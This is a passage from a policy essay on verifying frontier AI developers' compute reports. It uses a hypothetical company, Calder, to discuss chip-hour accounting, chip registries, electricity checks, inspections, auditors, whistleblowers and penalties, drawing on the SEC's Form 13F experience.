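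The most contestable of these choices is probably naming Calder's run at all, especially if the model stays in-house. A government that worried more about leaks than about preparation time could keep the dates from cyber defenders until training starts. A legislature that wanted voters to judge recent decisions might prefer to release precise holdings after one year instead of two. Calder's 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP falls on a boundary between the public size ranges, so a little extra training would change its entry to "above 3 × 10^26". The filing deadlines matter much less, apart from the one for the advance notice.

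### Do the uses add up?

The easiest check is whether Calder's reported uses plus its chips' idle time, all in chip-hours, equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the quarter.

| Use, July to September | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The large run | 210 | 19% |
| Other research and training | 375 | 34% |
| Serving customers | 386 | 35% |
| Idle or under repair | 133 | 12% |
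| Total | 1,104 | 100% |

This check catches careless errors, but a dishonest table can also add up. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a company could hide nearly two such runs in the idle line and five in "other research and training".

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and verifiers confirm as many entries as they can. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 70 million chip-hours, which is 6.4% of Calder's total for the quarter, so an auditor would have to confirm about 94% of the total to rule out a hidden run of that size. If Calder could spread the run over two quarters, the auditor would have to confirm about 97%.

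Cloud billing records are the easiest evidence to use. Ansari rates them as deployable now because providers already record chip types and chip-hours for their own purposes. But they don't cover chips that a company runs itself, and Calder owns 60% of its chips. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. With 160,000 leased chips, Calder would use half of the 70 million chip-hours in about nine days, whatever it used the chips for. These warnings would be more useful for finding small customers that are growing than for watching large ones.

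For Calder's own chips, the auditor has to start from Calder's job logs and test whether they are true. Software can help by classifying jobs from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If the software mislabelled 5% of 10,000 jobs, the auditor would have 500 errors to deal with. The accuracy figure comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a company that disguises its training.

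The auditor could also repeat a small part of a job and compare the results. Repeating 0.1% of the large run would take 1,000 chips about nine days. Scher and Thiergart think this is difficult between countries, because both sides would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work. It is easier for a domestic regulator, which could require Calder to set aside machines that only the auditor controls.

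### The chips that nobody counted

The first quarterly report mistakenly omits 40,000 of the leased chips, which are at a separate Tarn Cloud site under a lease-to-own contract. Tarn Cloud's accountants treat the contract as a sale, so Tarn Cloud leaves the chips off its list. Calder won't own them until it makes the final payment, and it compiles its list of rented chips from ordinary cloud invoices, which don't include this contract. Each company assumes the other is reporting the chips.

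| | As filed on 30 April | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Calder: owned | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Calder: rented from Tarn Cloud | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Tarn Cloud: rented out to Calder | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Tarn Cloud: owned | 210,000 | 250,000 |
| Delivered to Tarn Cloud, according to chip sellers | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Delivered but not reported as owned | 40,000 | 0 |

Comparing the two sides of the lease doesn't reveal the mistake, because both companies report 160,000 chips. Adding up Calder's uses doesn't reveal it either, because Calder left out both the chips and the work done on them.

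The comparison with sales does reveal the mistake. Chip sellers report delivering 250,000 H100-equivalents to Tarn Cloud, which lists only 210,000. A gap is normal for new deliveries, but these chips arrived more than a year ago. The regulator asks Tarn Cloud about them in May, and Tarn Cloud and Calder both file corrections. Calder's reported holding rises to 500,000 before any figure based on it is published, so outsiders can't work out the size of the mistake.

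A form like one the SEC uses could prevent this kind of mistake. When two investment managers share control of the same stock, one can report it for both, and the other files a short notice naming the manager that did. According to the SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020), 1,570 managers filed such notices for the end of 2018. A compute regulator could similarly require Calder to name whoever reports the chips that Calder uses but does not list. Calder would have named Tarn Cloud, and a computer could have found within seconds that Tarn Cloud had not reported them either.

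#### What a chip registry would add

Sales totals show that 40,000 chips are missing but not where they are. A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, type, owner and site. The maker would enter these details when it sold the chip, and every later owner would update them after moving, selling or scrapping it. The regulator could then look up the missing serial numbers and go to the last recorded site.

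The number of chips is manageable. There are an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, far fewer than the vehicles a large country registers. Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then monitor them.

A registry still has gaps. Smugglers won't update it, and owners of older chips may have lost the sales records. A chip can pass through a server assembler and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and errors can enter the record at each transfer. Google uses many of its own chips, so there may be no sale of those to an outside buyer, and the regulator would need figures from the factories that make them.

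### Electricity and site visits

Calder's large run should show clearly in its electricity use. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 200,000 chips would need roughly 220 megawatts at full power, or about 230 gigawatt-hours over 44 days. Actual use should be somewhat lower, because chips don't always draw their maximum. If the site had used only 60 gigawatt-hours, Calder could hardly have kept all 200,000 chips busy.

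For comparison, Ansari reports that BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. Calder's site could use well over 1,000 times as much.

Electricity use is better evidence of how long the chips were busy than of how much computing they did. If utilisation could be from 30% to 50%, the same 210 million chip-hours could mean a run of 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The check is still useful for enforcing a threshold. If Calder had reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26, it would have had to explain why its chips ran at 12% utilisation for six weeks.

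Meter readings also can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The regulator needs readings from any generators at the site as well as from the grid connection. The 40,000 missing chips would draw up to 44 megawatts, but neither company listed the site that held them, so the regulator would have had no reason to ask for its electricity bills.

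Site visits are the most direct check on the number of chips. An inspector doesn't have to examine all 200,000 at the training site. If 5% of the chips on Calder's list were missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. The company must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose. It could still move chips after the visit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Visits to declared sites won't find undeclared sites, and an inspector who looks at a rack of chips can't see what they are computing.

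#### What is ready now

A regulator with legal access to companies' records and buildings could start most of this work immediately. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring and billing records as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart say the same of physical inspections. Comparing chip sales with companies' holdings needs no new technology, but chip sellers would have to be required to report their deliveries.

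Checks built into the chips are much further away. One kind would estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answered servers in known places, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Another would count operations on the chip and report the total. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If the firms had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034.

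Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory use. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for them to stop a company determined to cheat. Ansari suggests adapting them for domestic rules where companies cooperate. Calder could attach the readings to its completion report, which would help settle whether the run was closer to 2.2 or 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

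Scher and Thiergart warn that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still need years of research, but they mainly considered governments that cheat on a treaty and have the resources to do it well. Calder is a company, and its invoices, lenders, suppliers or thousands of employees could expose a false report. Simple checks should therefore work better on Calder than on a hostile state, though probably not well enough to confirm 94% of its chip-hours in the first year.

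### The warning from Form 13F

These methods are useless if nobody is assigned to apply them. The SEC had this problem with Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their shareholdings every quarter. Its Office of Inspector General examined the form in *Review of the SEC's Section 13(f) Reporting Requirements* (2010).

Congress had expected the SEC to make extensive use of the data. But no division or office regularly reviewed the filings, according to findings quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, a journalism organisation. No office had the authority to review them, so none saw this as its job. More than 3,000 managers were filing at the time.

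Many errors went unnoticed until an outsider reported them. At the peak of each filing season, one SEC paralegal took about two dozen calls a week from students, academics, investors and bankers who had spotted problems. Corrections could take "many months", because some errors affected several quarters or years of filings.

The inspector general recommended a more structured format for the data and automatic error checks in the SEC's filing system. Staff had begun working on the checks in 2005. The review also found that the SEC needed a formal contract with the outside firm that prepared its official list of reportable shares. All of these recommendations were still open six months later, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2011).

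The SEC introduced a structured format for Form 13F in 2013 but made no substantive changes to the form. The filings' accuracy seems to have improved less than their format. *Form 13f (Mis) Filings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reported investors' complaints about glaring errors. When SEC staff analysed the filings for the end of 2018, they still had to adjust for apparent mistakes, such as figures in the wrong units.

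In 2020 the SEC proposed raising the reporting threshold from $100 million to $3.5 billion. This would have reduced the number of managers reporting holdings from 5,089 to 550 while keeping 90.8% of the reported value, but the threshold stayed at $100 million. Managers now file requests for confidential treatment electronically instead of on paper, according to PolicyRisk.

The lesson matters more for compute, because outsiders could at least read Form 13F filings. Most of Calder's entries stay confidential for months or years, so outsiders can't point out that 40,000 chips are missing, and the regulator has to find such errors itself. But at a threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents, it would have perhaps 13 full filers, few enough for staff to read every report line by line.

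A statute should name the office responsible for checking the filings and give it the power to demand corrections. The filing system should automatically reject impossible entries, such as an allocation that adds up to 110%. Each year, the office should also publish how many filings it checked, how many errors it found and how long the corrections took. If it found no errors for several years, Congress would have good reason to ask whether the checks were thorough.

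### Auditors

The regulator can't station staff in every company, and it may not want to hold copies of Calder's job logs and contracts, which would be valuable to thieves. As in Lifland's proposal, an outside auditor can examine them at Calder's offices and send the regulator only the conclusions.

To do this well, the auditor needs the purchase records, leases, electricity bills and job logs, and the right to interview staff and visit sites without notice. It should also see payments to suppliers, including those Calder doesn't regard as computing costs. An auditor who started with the payments would probably have found the lease-to-own contract, but one who started with Calder's list of chips would have missed it. For some jobs the auditor may need to read the code. Scher and Thiergart point out that even temporary access to code would help, because it provides correctly labelled examples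 for training the software that classifies jobs.

Making the auditor independent is harder than giving it access. If Calder chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead assign an auditor from an approved list and pay it from a levy on all the companies that file. The auditor should not sell Calder other services or own its shares, and it should report suspected fraud directly to the regulator. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and a shorter period might suit an industry that changes this quickly.

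There may be too few qualified people for strict rules at first. Anyone who can tell a training run from an experiment by reading job logs could probably earn more at a developer, and the regulator's staff will face the same temptation. The SEC's inspector general found that a blanket exemption had let some highly paid SEC employees avoid a one-year ban on contacting the agency after they left. A compute regulator should apply a similar ban to its senior staff and its auditors from the beginning, before any of them have job offers that the ban could affect.

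### Whistleblowers

The Calder engineers who send jobs to the missing chips would know about them, and so would the accounts staff who pay for them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and note that both have strong precedents. These methods are also among the few that could reveal an undeclared site or a deliberately mislabelled run.

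The SEC's old bounty programme, which offered rewards for tips, is a useful guide to what can go wrong in the office that receives them. In March 2010 the inspector general recommended basic improvements, including:

- an application form that asks how the person learned of the violation and what documents exist;
- rules on when staff should contact the person for more details;
- clear criteria for paying a reward;
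- a file for each application, and updates to the applicant on its progress.

These recommendations were still open a year later. By then Congress had created a new programme, under which the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

A compute programme could use a similar form, with questions about the site, the number of chips and who controls them. The programme should accept anonymous tips, forbid retaliation and override any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from talking to the regulator. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But undercounting chips is not obviously such a danger, so the law might not protect an employee who reported it.

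Tips have limits as a way to verify reports. If only five people at Calder know about a contract, managers can easily guess who reported it, even if the law guarantees anonymity. Employees also can't report an honest mistake they haven't noticed. The engineers using the 40,000 chips would have had no reason to think the chips hadn't been counted.

### Penalties for late and false filings

In September 2024 the SEC settled cases against 11 investment managers that had failed to file Form 13F. Nine paid a total of more than $3.4 million, and the other two, which had reported themselves and cooperated, paid nothing for those violations, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges 11 Institutional Investment Managers for Failing to Report Certain Securities* (2024). Mondaq's *Firms Fail to File 13Fs Fines Follow* reports that individual penalties ranged from $175,000 to $725,000 and that one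 manager had to make more than 50 late filings.

Fifty quarterly filings would cover more than 12 years. The SEC estimated in 2020 that the form costs a smaller manager $15,000 to $30,000 a year, so skipping 50 filings would have saved about $190,000 to $375,000. The smallest penalty would not have offset that saving. Such a long backlog also suggests that a missing form could go unnoticed for years.

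For a company like Calder, a fixed fine would need to be far larger. At $2.50 per chip-hour, its run costs about $526 million, so a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation, would add 0.2%. A developer that wanted to keep a run secret would pay that without much thought. It would make more sense to set penalties as a share of the run's computing cost. These figures are illustrative:

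| Violation | Penalty | For Calder's run |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report late | $50,000 a day after one warning | – |
| Advance notice late | 1% of the run's computing cost for each week | $5.3 million a week |
| Knowingly false figure for a run | At least 10% of its computing cost | At least $53 million |
| Honest error that the company reports first | None | – |

The penalty for a late advance notice should rise with the delay, because the warning loses value every week and is worth nothing once the run is over. A senior executive should have to sign each report and be personally liable for knowingly false statements, since shareholders would otherwise bear the whole cost. The regulator should also be able to order an audit at the company's expense, which may worry a secretive developer more than a fine.

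The case of the missing 40,000 chips falls between these categories. Neither company lied, but neither reported the gap before the regulator found it. A small fixed fine for each would be reasonable. If the regulator fined only Tarn Cloud, Calder could keep assuming that its suppliers were counting its chips. Fining both would give each a reason to check with the other before the next report.
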